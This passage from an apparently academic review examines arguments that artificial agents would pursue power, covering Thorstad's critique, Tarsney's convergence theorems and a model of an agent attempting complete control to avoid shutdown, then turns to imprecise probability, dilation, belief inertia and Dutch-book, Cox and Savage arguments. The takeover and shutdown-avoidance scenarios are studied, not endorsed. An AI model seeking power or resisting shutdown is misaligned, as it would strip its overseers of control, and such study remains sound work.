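Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe has to show that a wide range of agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, and that a tendency to keep options open doesn't establish this. He also objects that counting swaps ignores what designers do. A person can help, mug, insult or murder an old lady, and most ways of swapping the moral values of these acts would rank helping below at least one of the others. We wouldn't conclude from this that a moderately decent person is likely to harm her.

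Thorstad's best objection is what he calls the Dreamland Problem. Designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, and the agent can never leave this network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of every path available elsewhere, so the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to enter it. A defender of the argument could accept this, but then designers would have an easy way to make systems harmless. The defender could instead say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much alike, but then the number of states can't be used to argue that agents will avoid shutdown either.

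An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares divides the universe into regions. They prove that an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about whenever this lets it achieve more elsewhere. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live. They can do so in the model by setting a number, but whether real training can do the same is a large part of the dispute. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also denies that Turner's theorems support the argument for catastrophe, and extends the criticism to a leading informal defence of convergence.

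### Tarsney's definitions of power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) looks for results that assume less about the agent and its situation. In Tarsney's model, an agent that maximises expected utility moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. Each branch gives the agent a set of lotteries (probability distributions over those outcomes) to choose from, and Tarsney treats having more power as having a larger set.

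He represents ignorance of the agent's goals by allowing any prior over utility functions that has three properties:

- It is symmetric, so swapping the utilities of different outcomes never changes the probability.
- It is regular, so it gives some probability to every region of the space of utility functions that has a non-zero volume.
- It is almost surely non-uniform, so it gives zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally.

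Unlike Gallow, he doesn't assume that the utilities of different outcomes are independent. He defines three strengths of convergence, each of which must hold for every prior with these properties. A means is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the branch that offers more of it as the branch that offers less. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose that branch than the other, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

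| Type of power | When branch A gives more power than branch B | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A offers every lottery that B offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | All of B's lotteries lie inside A's set, away from its edges | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A's set would include B's and more if we relabelled B's outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | B's set would lie inside A's, away from its edges, if we relabelled B's outcomes | Strict |

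The result for inclusion holds because A contains every lottery in B, so an agent loses nothing by choosing A, and under some utility functions one of the additional lotteries is better. With interiority, the agent can improve slightly on its favorite lottery in B by choosing a lottery in A that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It will therefore accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach A.

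Relabelling outcomes weakens the result. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down gives more power by permuted inclusion. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely. The additional lower lottery never changes which way the agent goes.

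Tarsney uses inclusion and interiority to explain some items on Bostrom's list. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, namely what happens without it, and a surviving agent could get roughly the same lottery by doing nothing. An agent that gains free information can always ignore it. But most real choices involve trade-offs, so one branch rarely offers everything another does.

### Options that power can't rank

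Tarsney proves that no power ranking that covers every pair of branches can be even weakly convergent. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one branch lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other branch lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, with the other three at 1/6 each.

| Agent | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of raising one |
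|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0, the others 1 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, the others 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer could be certain that the agent is easy to please but have no idea which outcome it dislikes, or be certain that it is hard to please but have no idea which outcome it likes. Priors with Tarsney's three properties can come arbitrarily close to either state. So even when we have no idea which outcomes the agent prefers, the probability that it chooses the first branch can be almost 1 or almost 0.

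Tarsney thinks convergence is more informative when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position has higher expected utility for any agent, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. In a world where many agents keep one another in check and seeking power is risky, the results may be of little use for predicting an agent's behavior.

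Tarsney leaves open how likely an agent is to seek power when it may fail. Some numbers come from an invented case. An agent can accept a default outcome or try to take complete control. If it succeeds, with probability p, it gets its favourite outcome, and if it fails, its operators shut it down. Shutdown is another of the possible outcomes. The observer's prior gives each outcome a utility of 1 − vᵏ, where v is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. There are so many outcomes that the favourite has a utility of almost 1. The probability that the agent makes the attempt is then about

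1 − (1 − p)^(1/k) / 2

| Prior | Average utility of an outcome | Attempt if p = 0.1 | Attempt if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 10, easy to please | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| k = 1, uniform | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| k = 1/4, hard to please | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Under every symmetric prior, the probability that the agent prefers an attempt to the default is at least 1/2. The agent is as likely to prefer shutdown to the default as the reverse, and if it prefers shutdown, it also prefers an attempt, which is never worse for it than certain shutdown. How far the probability exceeds 1/2 depends on the prior. Even the minimum assumes that we have no more reason to expect the agent to dislike shutdown than to dislike the default.

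An agent can seek power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each of them has absolute power to choose the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't defer to one another.

### Is symmetry a neutral assumption?

Tarsney's results hold for every prior in a large class, so we don't have to choose a single prior. Two observers who disagree about how hard the agent is to please can still agree that the agent is more likely than not to choose a branch that offers strictly more lotteries. Someone who represents her uncertainty with a set of priors can draw the same conclusion if every prior in the set belongs to the class.

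The class still depends on the list of outcomes, because symmetry is a form of the principle of indifference. Suppose the left branch leads to outcome X, and the right branch lets the agent choose between Y and Z. Under a symmetric prior, each of the three is equally likely to be the best (ignoring ties), so the agent goes right with probability 2/3. If we instead describe X more finely, as four outcomes that the agent can choose among, only two of the six outcomes are on the right, so a symmetric prior gives a probability of 1/3 for going right.

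Only the description of the situation has changed. By permuted inclusion, the right branch gives more power on the first list, and the left branch gives more on the second. This is the problem of the book of unknown colour again. Thorstad's Dreamland uses the same device, splitting one harmless outcome into many.

If the agent sees the four versions of X as almost the same, the first list describes its choice better. If it cares about the differences between them as much as about the difference between Y and Z, the second list does. So we need to know something about what the agent values before we can say which prior is symmetric in the relevant way. This weakens the two results that rely on relabelling outcomes.

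The results for inclusion and interiority don't rely on symmetry. An agent that can get everything in B by choosing A has no reason to choose B, however likely each utility function is. But the results do require the two branches to share outcomes, and describing outcomes in enough detail can prevent this. If the agent cares about the difference between being destroyed and surviving but doing nothing, those are different outcomes, and survival no longer includes everything that destruction offers. Similarly, an agent with nearly absolute power could arrange the world in almost any way it liked, but it couldn't bring about a history in which it never took power.

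Tarsney considers agents that are averse to seeking power for its own sake. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, such an aversion is as likely as an attraction to seeking power, so weak and strict convergence might still hold. This is another use of indifference, and it is hard to defend for a system whose developers have trained it not to seize control.

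## How does a set of probabilities represent ignorance, and can it learn?

Someone who finds several priors equally defensible can keep them all instead of choosing one. The resulting set of probability functions, called a credal set, represents an imprecise state of belief. A proposition's lower probability is the smallest probability that any function in the set assigns to it, and its upper probability is the largest.

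The three priors on w, the weight that a system's utility function gives to human welfare, form a small credal set. They give probabilities of 0.29, 0.50 and 0.75 that w is at least 1/2, so the lower probability is 0.29 and the upper is 0.75. The upper probability of a proposition is 1 minus the lower probability of its negation, so the lower and upper probabilities that w is below 1/2 are 0.25 and 0.71.

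Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities* that whatever is true of every function in the set is true of the person's state of belief. Someone with these three priors is less than 80 per cent confident that w is at least 1/2, because all three functions give that a probability below 0.8. But there is no answer to whether she thinks it more likely than not, because the three probabilities are not all on the same side of 0.5.

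When she receives evidence, she applies Bayes' rule to each function separately and discards any function that gave the evidence zero probability. Suppose a system passes up a chance to cheat. All three functions give this a probability of 0.9 if w is at least 1/2 and 0.3 otherwise, so the observation triples each function's odds that w is at least 1/2.

| Uniform quantity | Probability that w ≥ 1/2 before | Probability after |
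|---|---|---|
| Square root of w | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| w | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| w² | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The range moves from 0.29–0.75 to 0.55–0.90. Under all three functions, w is now more likely than not to be at least 1/2, so she believes this.

### Why a set contains more information than an interval

People often report only the lower and upper probabilities, but this leaves out how the functions relate the probability of one proposition to that of another. Suppose developers tested system A slightly more carefully than system B, and every function in an observer's set gives A a probability of being safe that is 0.01 higher than B's. Her intervals might be 0.30–0.76 for A and 0.29–0.75 for B. From the intervals alone, she seems to have no view about which system is safer, although the full set shows that she is more confident in A.

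Sets of probabilities can also preserve agreement that averaging loses. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), two forecasters agree that two companies' AI systems are independent of each other. One forecaster gives each system a 1/3 probability of having a harmful goal, and the other gives each 2/3. Their probabilities that both systems have harmful goals are 1/9 and 4/9, which average 5/18. But the average for each system alone is 1/2, so independence would require 1/4. The systems are therefore not independent under the averaged probabilities, although both forecasters think they are. A set containing just the two original probability functions keeps their agreement. The philosopher Isaac Levi, an early advocate of credal sets, required every set to include all such averages, which would rule out this two-function set.

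### Three readings of an imprecise credence

A researcher who reports a 10 to 50 per cent probability that a system will have a harmful goal could mean more than one thing. She might have no exact credence, even after perfect reflection. Levi called this an indeterminate belief and thought it the interesting case. Or she might have an exact credence that she can't find by introspection. In that case one probability function in the set matches her credence, and the others are included only because she can't tell which one it is.

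A third possibility is that the words "her credence" are vague, like the word "tall". Just as we could draw the line between tall and not tall in many acceptable places, there might be many acceptable ways of matching her state of mind to an exact probability function. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* adopts a rule for comparing credences that comes from this approach to vague language. Under this rule, someone is determinately more confident in one proposition than another only if every function in the set gives the first a higher probability. If the functions disagree, it is indeterminate which proposition the person regards as more likely.

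Someone with no exact credence can behave differently from someone with an exact but hidden one. A person whose credence is exactly 1/2 is indifferent between betting on a proposition and betting against it, so adding a penny to one of the prizes will settle her choice. A person whose credence is indeterminate may remain undecided even with the extra penny. The philosopher Mark Kaplan describes this as the difference between judging two options equally good and not having reached a judgment.

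### Why Levi, Walley and Joyce prefer sets

Levi argued that a person may refuse to give an exact probability out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence makes any exact number arbitrary (quoted in Elga, *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*). He also thought that one person can be divided the way a committee can. Someone torn between two analyses of how training works need not have settled on a compromise between them.

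The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book gave the subject its standard mathematical treatment, held that reasoning cannot extract a most probable hypothesis from almost no information. "There are limits to the power of reason," he wrote. He interpreted lower and upper probabilities as buying and selling prices. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if w is at least 1/2, and someone could eventually check whether it is. A person with the three priors would pay up to 29 cents for the ticket and would sell one for 75 cents or more. At prices in between, she would neither buy nor sell.

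The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti required a single fair price for each bet, so that anyone unwilling to buy at a price must be willing to sell at it. Walley dropped this requirement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, a person's buying prices then meet reasonable standards of consistency exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of probability functions. De Finetti's argument that inconsistent credences expose a person to certain loss therefore has a counterpart for sets, but it is weaker in one respect, because different sets can produce the same prices.

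The philosopher James Joyce's view starts from differences in evidence, which Vallinder illustrates with three urns of a hundred marbles each. The first has 50 black and 50 white marbles, the second has black and white marbles in an unknown ratio, and the third has marbles of unknown colours. For a random draw from the first urn, the credence in black should be 1/2. The principle of indifference also gives 1/2 for the second. For the third, the principle's answer depends on which list of colours we use, as with the book of unknown colour. Joyce thinks that finding the correct list wouldn't solve the main problem, because any exact credence would be more specific than the evidence supports.

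Joyce's central distinction is between the balance of evidence, which is how far it favours one side, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. Someone who has watched a fair coin land heads about 50 times in 100 has weighty, balanced evidence. Someone holding a coin of unknown bias has hardly any evidence, and it favours neither side. If credence in heads is a single number, it is 1/2 for both coins. With sets, it is 1/2 for the fair coin and the interval from 0 to 1 for the unknown coin.

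Defenders of exact credences can reply that the difference appears in how the credences would change. Suppose someone starts by treating every bias as equally likely. One head raises her credence in heads on the next toss from 1/2 to 2/3. After 50 heads and 50 tails, one more head raises it only from 1/2 to about 0.505. This is a good reply to the charge that a precise believer can't represent the weight of evidence at all. But it doesn't explain why someone might prefer to bet on the fair coin, since both bets have the same expected value.

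Someone with precise credences also has difficulty being neutral about everything at once. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* gives the example of a person who has a credence of 1/2 that each of two tosses of an alien coin will land on a given side, and 0.51 that the second will if the first does. Her credence that both will land on that side must then be 0.255, although she has as little evidence about the pair as about each toss.

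The width of an interval doesn't reliably measure how little evidence someone has. If two equally trustworthy witnesses disagree about which way a coin is biased, the interval may stay wide even with more testimony. Joyce also describes an urn in which every coin biased towards heads has a partner equally biased towards tails. A coin drawn from this urn could have any bias, yet the symmetry supports a credence of exactly 1/2 that it will land heads.

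### How a set treats the cube factory

*How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) uses credal sets to avoid the contradiction in the cube factory example. In Bradley's version, the factory makes cubes with sides up to 2 metres long. The probability that a cube's side is at most 1 metre is 1/2 if we assign equal probability to two equal ranges of length, but 1/4 if we assign equal probability to four equal ranges of face area.

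Bradley's solution depends on two ways a set can treat possibilities alike. Strong invariance means that swapping two possibilities leaves every function in the set unchanged. Weak invariance allows the swap to change a function, as long as the result is also in the set. Suppose one function gives a probability of 0.9 to drawing a red marble and 0.1 to drawing a blue one. Weak invariance requires only that another function in the set gives 0.1 to red and 0.9 to blue.

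Bradley thinks strong invariance is appropriate when we know of a real symmetry, and weak invariance when we merely lack a reason to treat the possibilities differently. We know of no symmetry in the cube factory, so weak invariance is enough. A set can be weakly invariant for both length and area, while every function in the set still gives the same probability to a side of at most 1 metre and a face of at most 1 square metre.

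This removes the contradiction, but the resulting range of probabilities is very wide. Any function in such a set gives at least one of the four area ranges a probability of 1/4 or less. Swapping area ranges produces a function that gives small cubes at most 1/4, and swapping the two length ranges then produces one that gives them at least 3/4. That leaves at most 1/4 for the other three area ranges, so one of them has at most 1/12, and another swap gives small cubes at most 1/12. By repeating these steps, we can get as close as we like to 0 and to 1. So the credal set resolves the paradox by leaving the probability of small cubes almost completely open, which is reasonable if we know nothing else about the factory.

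### Which priors belong in the set?

The range of 0.29 to 0.75 for an acceptable goal came from choosing three powers of w. Including every power from 0.1 to 10 would widen it to 0.07 to 0.999, and with no limit on the powers it would extend from 0 to 1. With a set of probabilities, we don't have to choose a single parametrisation, but we still have to decide which ones to include.

Chances are objective probabilities, such as a fair coin's 0.5 probability of landing heads. Under the chance grounding thesis, which the philosopher Roger White formulated but did not endorse, a person's credences should cover all the chances her evidence leaves open. If she knows only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.2 and 0.8, her credence should be that whole range. Joyce's urn of paired coins shows that this rule is too simple, so Vallinder revises it. In his version, her set of probability functions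 contains every function we can get by averaging over the possible chances in a way that fits the evidence.

Much ordinary evidence isn't about chances. Vallinder knows that his friend Jakob loves spicy food and has eaten a very hot curry with him a few times in the past year. A credence of 0.9 that Jakob will eat that curry tonight seems too high and 0.001 too low, but it is hard to say which chances the evidence excludes. Evidence about an AI's goals is similar. Knowing that developers trained a system on human writing may make some priors on w unreasonable without giving a range for the chance that w is at least 1/2.

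Another method is to start with the judgments a person accepts and include in the set every probability function consistent with them. Suppose she gives each of two traits of a friendly goal a probability of 0.9 but has no view about how the traits are related. The probability that a system has both must then be between 0.8 and 0.9. For ten such traits, the probability that it has all of them can be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. A counting argument that treated the ten traits as independent would give 0.35. She avoids assuming independence, but she still needs support for the 0.9 she gives each trait.

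Some advocates of sets hold that imprecise credences are permissible but never required. On this view, two people with the same evidence could choose different ranges and both be rational. This is easier to defend than a rule that fixes the set exactly, but it weakens the complaint that a single number is arbitrary, since the ends of a range can be arbitrary too.

If we assign weights to the functions in the set and act on the weighted average, we return to a single probability. Equal weights for the three priors on w, for example, give 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical defense of using sets without weights, arguing that a model of belief should be only as complicated as its purpose requires.

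### Dilation

Learning something can make a credal set less precise. In dilation, a probability interval widens whatever is learned. In White's example, an observer knows nothing about a claim, P, so her credence in P is the interval from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether P is true paints over both sides of a fair coin. He writes whichever is true, "P" or "not P", on the heads side, and the false one on the tails side. He then tosses the coin, and it lands with "P" facing up.

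Before the toss, every function in her set gives heads a probability of 1/2. Let x be the probability that one of these functions gives to P. The coin shows "P" if P is true and it lands heads, or if P is false and it lands tails. Therefore

P(heads | "P" shows) = (x/2) / (x/2 + (1 − x)/2) = x

If the coin shows "not P" instead, the probability of heads is 1 − x.

| Probability of P | Probability of heads if "P" shows | Probability of heads if "not P" shows |
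|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Since x takes every value from 0 to 1, her credence in heads spreads from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval, whichever side shows.

White considers this dilation a serious defect. A label the observer can't interpret seems irrelevant to how a fair coin landed. She also knows in advance that her credence in heads will be the interval from 0 to 1 whatever she sees. By the reflection principle, which says that present credences should match expected future ones, it seems she should have that interval already. She could avoid dilation by changing her credence in P to 1/2 instead, but this is no better, because she knew from the start that one of the two labels would show.

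The best reply is that the label is relevant to how the coin landed. Suppose P is the claim that she has just won the lottery. If "P" shows, she should be almost certain that the coin landed tails, because her friend almost certainly wrote "not P" on the heads side. The label leaves her credence in heads unchanged only if her credence in P is exactly 1/2. If she has no exact credence in P, she can't tell whether the label should raise or lower her credence in heads, or by how much.

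The reflection objection also looks weaker when we examine each function separately. Under each function, the probability of heads after the toss is equally likely to be x or 1 − x. These average 1/2, so each function satisfies the principle. The interval is the same after either label, but the set differs because a function that gives heads 0.8 after "P" gives it 0.2 after "not P". Some of the imprecision also existed before the toss, since the probability that the coin would land heads and show "P" already ranged from 0 to 1/2.

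These replies explain why dilation happens, and the opinions of a group of people with different exact credences in P would spread out in the same way without anyone making a mistake. But dilation is still a problem for decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved that, for someone with exact credences, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Dilation undermines this result for credal sets, although philosophers have tried to salvage part of it. Dilation also confirms that a wider interval doesn't always mean less evidence.

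### Belief inertia

Belief inertia is the failure of a very wide credal set to narrow as evidence comes in. Consider again the hypotheses that a system values what its designers intended (D) or high scores on its tests (S), and suppose the observer's set contains every possible prior on them. If a function begins by giving D a probability of x, then seeing the system pass up a chance to cheat changes this to

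3x / (1 + 2x)

A function that started at 0.5 moves to 0.75, but one that started at 0.25 moves to 0.5 and takes its place. Functions that started at 0 and 1 don't move. The set therefore still has a function at every value from 0 to 1, no matter how many such observations follow.

With only two hypotheses, we can solve the problem by excluding extreme priors. If every function starts with a probability for D between 0.01 and 0.99, ten independent observations of this kind raise the lowest probability of D to about 0.998. Excluding extreme priors doesn't work for learning an unknown frequency, such as how often a training method produces harmful goals.

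Bradley describes a family of priors for frequencies. Suppose we examine n systems and find h with harmful goals. The probability that the next one has a harmful goal is then

(γλ + h) / (λ + n)

where γ is the initial probability and λ determines how slowly it changes. A prior with λ = 100 counts for as much as 100 observations. These three priors all start with a probability of 1/2:

| λ | Probability after 100 systems with no harmful goal |
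|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.495 |

The prediction from each prior would eventually get close to the true frequency. But if the set includes every positive λ, there are always some priors whose predictions have barely changed. If γ can also be anything between 0 and 1, the range for the next system stays at 0 to 1, however many systems we examine. The set still doesn't represent complete ignorance, because every prior in it gives a probability of at most 1/2 to finding exactly one harmful goal in the next two systems.

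Joyce mentioned that we could exclude priors whose initial probability is close to 0 or 1 and priors that rule out some range of frequencies. Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. If the initial probabilities cover the range from 0.1 to 0.9, they will still cover it after any observations. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* adds that evidence doesn't tell us how close to 0 or 1 a prior must be before we exclude it.

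### A credal set that narrows

Bradley's solution is to limit λ instead of γ. Walley had already proposed this idea, now known as the imprecise Dirichlet model. If s is the largest λ allowed, then

lower probability = h / (n + s)

upper probability = (h + s) / (n + s)

Before we examine any systems, the interval is 0 to 1. With s = 2, finding no harmful goal in 10 systems gives an interval of 0 to 0.17 for the next one, and finding none in 100 gives 0 to 0.02. If one of 10 systems had a harmful goal, the interval would be 0.08 to 0.25. The width is s/(n + s), so it shrinks towards zero as n grows.

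The model also avoids a problem with the principle of indifference, whose probabilities depend on how we list the possibilities. A common precise rule, which adds one imaginary observation to each category, has the same problem. After 10 systems with no harmful goal, it gives a probability of 1/12 that the next system has a harmful goal if the categories are "harmful" and "harmless", but 1/19 if we divide "harmless" into eight kinds. The imprecise model gives an interval of 0 to 0.17 with either list. Bradley notes that no single probability function can be unaffected by such changes of description.

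The choice of s still makes a difference. With no harmful goal found, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is as follows:

| s | After 10 systems | After 100 systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

We get all these intervals by assuming that the next system is like those we have examined. Under every prior in the set, the systems are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. This could be reasonable for the 101st system from the same training process, if our examination can detect harmful goals. It is much harder to justify for the first system capable of escaping human control. If we decide that only systems of that kind are relevant, then n is 0 and the interval is 0 to 1 again.

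### Is belief inertia everywhere?

Joyce accepts belief inertia for someone who knows nothing about a coin, because that person also doesn't know how earlier tosses should affect their opinion. Walley likewise thought that total ignorance before the evidence naturally leads to total ignorance after it. Vallinder argues that the problem also arises outside such unusual cases.

He argues against the view that a credal set must contain every function compatible with the evidence, and no others. Before a person has any evidence, this view excludes very few functions. She should match her credence to a known chance, but that rule applies only once she learns the chance. So her initial credence in every proposition that could be true or false is the interval from 0 to 1.

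Vallinder then asks how she could narrow a credence of 0 to 1. Inferring a coin's chance of heads from its shape requires some confidence that the time of day doesn't affect the toss. Following an expert requires some confidence that the person is an expert. Her credences in these propositions also start at 0 to 1, so they can't help her narrow it. He concludes that her credence in any proposition stays at 0 to 1 unless her evidence logically implies that it is true or that it is false.

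She could escape by excluding some priors from the start, but then she would be going beyond her evidence, which was the original objection to exact credences. Vallinder also considers discarding functions that gave a very low probability to what she observed. This would let her learn, but the result could depend on the order in which she received the evidence, and she might end up with no functions at all.

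Bradley agrees that a person in complete ignorance can't learn, but doesn't think this is a special problem for sets. If someone doesn't know what A and B mean, no theory can determine how learning A should affect her credence in B. Even a precise prior can give absurd results without further constraints. For example, it can give heads a probability of 1/2 on each of two tosses but make a second head almost impossible after a first. We usually know enough to exclude such priors. Once we know that the observations are repeated tosses of one coin, we can use exchangeable priors and limit λ.

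This convincingly answers the claim that credal sets can't learn, but it concedes much of Vallinder's argument against deriving the set from the evidence alone. Bradley says the limit on λ reflects a person's attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how willing she is to risk error by drawing conclusions early. One of Vallinder's own suggestions is to allow people some freedom in choosing their initial sets. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* recommends that anyone who wants evidence alone to determine belief consider the philosopher Henry Kyburg's theory, which, like Keynes's, treats probability as an objective feature of arguments.

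With exchangeable observations, different attitudes to risk matter less as the observations accumulate. After 100 systems with no harmful goal, someone with s = 2 has an upper probability of 0.02 and someone with s = 100 has one of 0.50. After 10,000 such systems, the values are 0.0002 and 0.01. For a kind of system that no one has yet built, there are no such observations to make the probabilities converge.

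## Does rationality require a single number?

The problems with learning from a wide credal set would not arise if every rational person had an exact credence in every proposition. Three classic arguments try to show that rationality requires exact credences. Elga, a leading defender of precision, allows that people with the same evidence may have different exact credences, so he doesn't need to solve the cube factory problem.

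### Dutch books

The Dutch book argument goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. Suppose a woman values two tickets at 60 cents each. One pays a dollar if a system's goal is harmful, and the other pays a dollar if it is not. A bookmaker can sell her both for $1.20. Exactly one will pay, so she loses 20 cents whatever the goal is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. A bookmaker can make one against a person if and only if that person's prices break the rules of probability.

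The argument assumes, as de Finetti did, that she buys and sells each ticket at the same price. Walley dropped that assumption. Suppose she buys the first ticket for at most 10 cents and sells it for at least 80. Her matching prices for the second ticket are at most 20 cents to buy and at least 90 to sell. If the bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays at most 30 cents and receives a dollar. If he buys both from her, he pays at least $1.70 and receives a dollar. So he can't guarantee himself a profit, even though she has no single price for either ticket.

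### Cox's theorem

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without mentioning bets. He assumed that the plausibility of a proposition, given some evidence, is a real number, and that the plausibility of its negation depends only on that number. He also assumed that some function F gives the plausibility of two propositions together:

(A and B | C) = F[(A | C), (B | A and C)]

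We can build up the plausibility of three propositions together by starting with either the first two or the last two. The results must agree, so

F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z))

Given some further conditions, such as smoothness, this forces F to be multiplication once we rescale the numbers. The assumption about negation then makes the rescaled plausibilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern later found a counterexample with a finite list of possibilities, so the further conditions matter.

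A more basic difficulty is Cox's first assumption, that every plausibility is a real number. It implies that any two propositions can be compared in plausibility, and Keynes denied that they always can. Cox showed that someone who measures plausibility by one number should use probabilities, but not that one number is enough. A believer with a credal set can accept Cox's rules for each probability function in the set.

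### Savage's theorem

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage started from a person's preferences between acts, where an act gives an outcome for each possible state of the world. He required these preferences to be complete, so that for any two acts she prefers one or is indifferent. He also required the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states should not affect her preference between them. Together with several other conditions, these requirements guarantee that her preferences rank acts by expected utility under exactly one probability function.

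This is a stronger argument than Cox's, because the theorem derives the numbers instead of assuming them. But completeness rules out people who have not reached a judgment about two acts, and imprecise credences are meant to describe those people. Elga cites a review by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane of theorems that represent incomplete preferences with imprecise probabilities or utilities.

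### Ellsberg's urn

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, then a young economist, challenged the sure-thing principle. An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball at random, and each of these bets pays $100 if it wins:

| Bet | Wins on | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | 1/3 |
| 2 | Black | 0 to 2/3 |
| 3 | Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 |
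| 4 | Black or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people prefer bet 1 to bet 2, and bet 4 to bet 3. If they were maximising expected utility with a single probability function, the first preference would imply that P(red) > P(black). The second would imply that

P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow)

and therefore that P(black) > P(red). No probability function satisfies both conditions. Changing the utility of money can't help, because every bet has the same two possible payoffs.

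In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler points out that a set of probabilities can account for both choices. Suppose a person follows maxmin expected utility, choosing the option whose lowest expected utility across her credal set is highest. If a dollar counts as one unit of utility, the lowest expected utilities of the four bets are 33, 0, 33 and 67, so she chooses bets 1 and 4.

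Savage's argument is that yellow should not affect her choice within either pair, since bets 1 and 2 both lose on yellow and bets 3 and 4 both win on it. Both pairs therefore offer her the same choice between red and black, but she chooses differently in each. Savage used his principles to check his own decisions. When the French economist Maurice Allais led him into a similar conflict, he thought again and changed one of his choices. But Ellsberg reported that when Savage was tested on the urn, he wanted to keep the choices his principles forbid.

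Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist, gave a better argument for Savage's side in a reply to Ellsberg. He considered two packages of bets that depend on a fair coin. The first gives bet 1 on heads and bet 4 on tails, and the second gives bet 2 on heads and bet 3 on tails. Someone with the common preferences prefers the first package's bet whichever way the coin lands, so it seems she should prefer the first package. But both packages give a one-half chance of $100 whatever the colour of the ball.

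She can reply that the coin acts as a hedge, because the unknown proportion of black balls cancels out in both packages before the toss but not after it. This explains her preferences. The drawback is that after the toss she would pay to exchange one package's bet for the other's, although she saw no difference between the packages beforehand.

The urn is also weaker evidence about belief than about choice. Someone could have a credence of exactly 1/3 in black but dislike betting on chances she knows little about. Her choices would violate Savage's principle even though her credences were precise.

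### Elga's two bets

Elga grants that an exact credence often seems out of place. If a stranger pulled a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, most of us would have only a rough idea of how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. But Elga objects that no acceptable rule connects such a rough credence to action.

He imagines someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally. She will be offered bet A on a proposition H and, immediately afterward, bet B. She knows this in advance, and also that her opinion about H will not change between the two offers.

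| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Accept A only | −$10 | +$15 |
| Accept B only | +$15 | −$10 |
| Accept both | +$5 | +$5 |
| Refuse both | $0 | $0 |

If her credence in H is exactly x, bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25x dollars, which is positive when x is below 0.6. Bet B has an expected value of 25x − 10, which is positive when x is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so a person with a precise credence never refuses both bets.

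Now suppose her credence ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Each bet has positive expected utility under some probability functions in her set and negative expected utility under others. Under a permissive rule such as E-admissibility, which allows any option that maximises expected utility for at least one function, she may refuse A and then refuse B, even though accepting both would guarantee her five dollars.

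Isaac Levi accepted this result. He thought that a person need not use the same probability function for two separate decisions. Seidenfeld, discussing a definition of a coward as someone who takes neither side of a generous bet, wrote that "cowards may be rational". Elga asks people who find refusing both bets acceptable to imagine the case vividly, and admits that he has no further argument against them. When the person offered the bets knows the whole arrangement in advance, Elga's verdict that refusing both is irrational is hard to reject.

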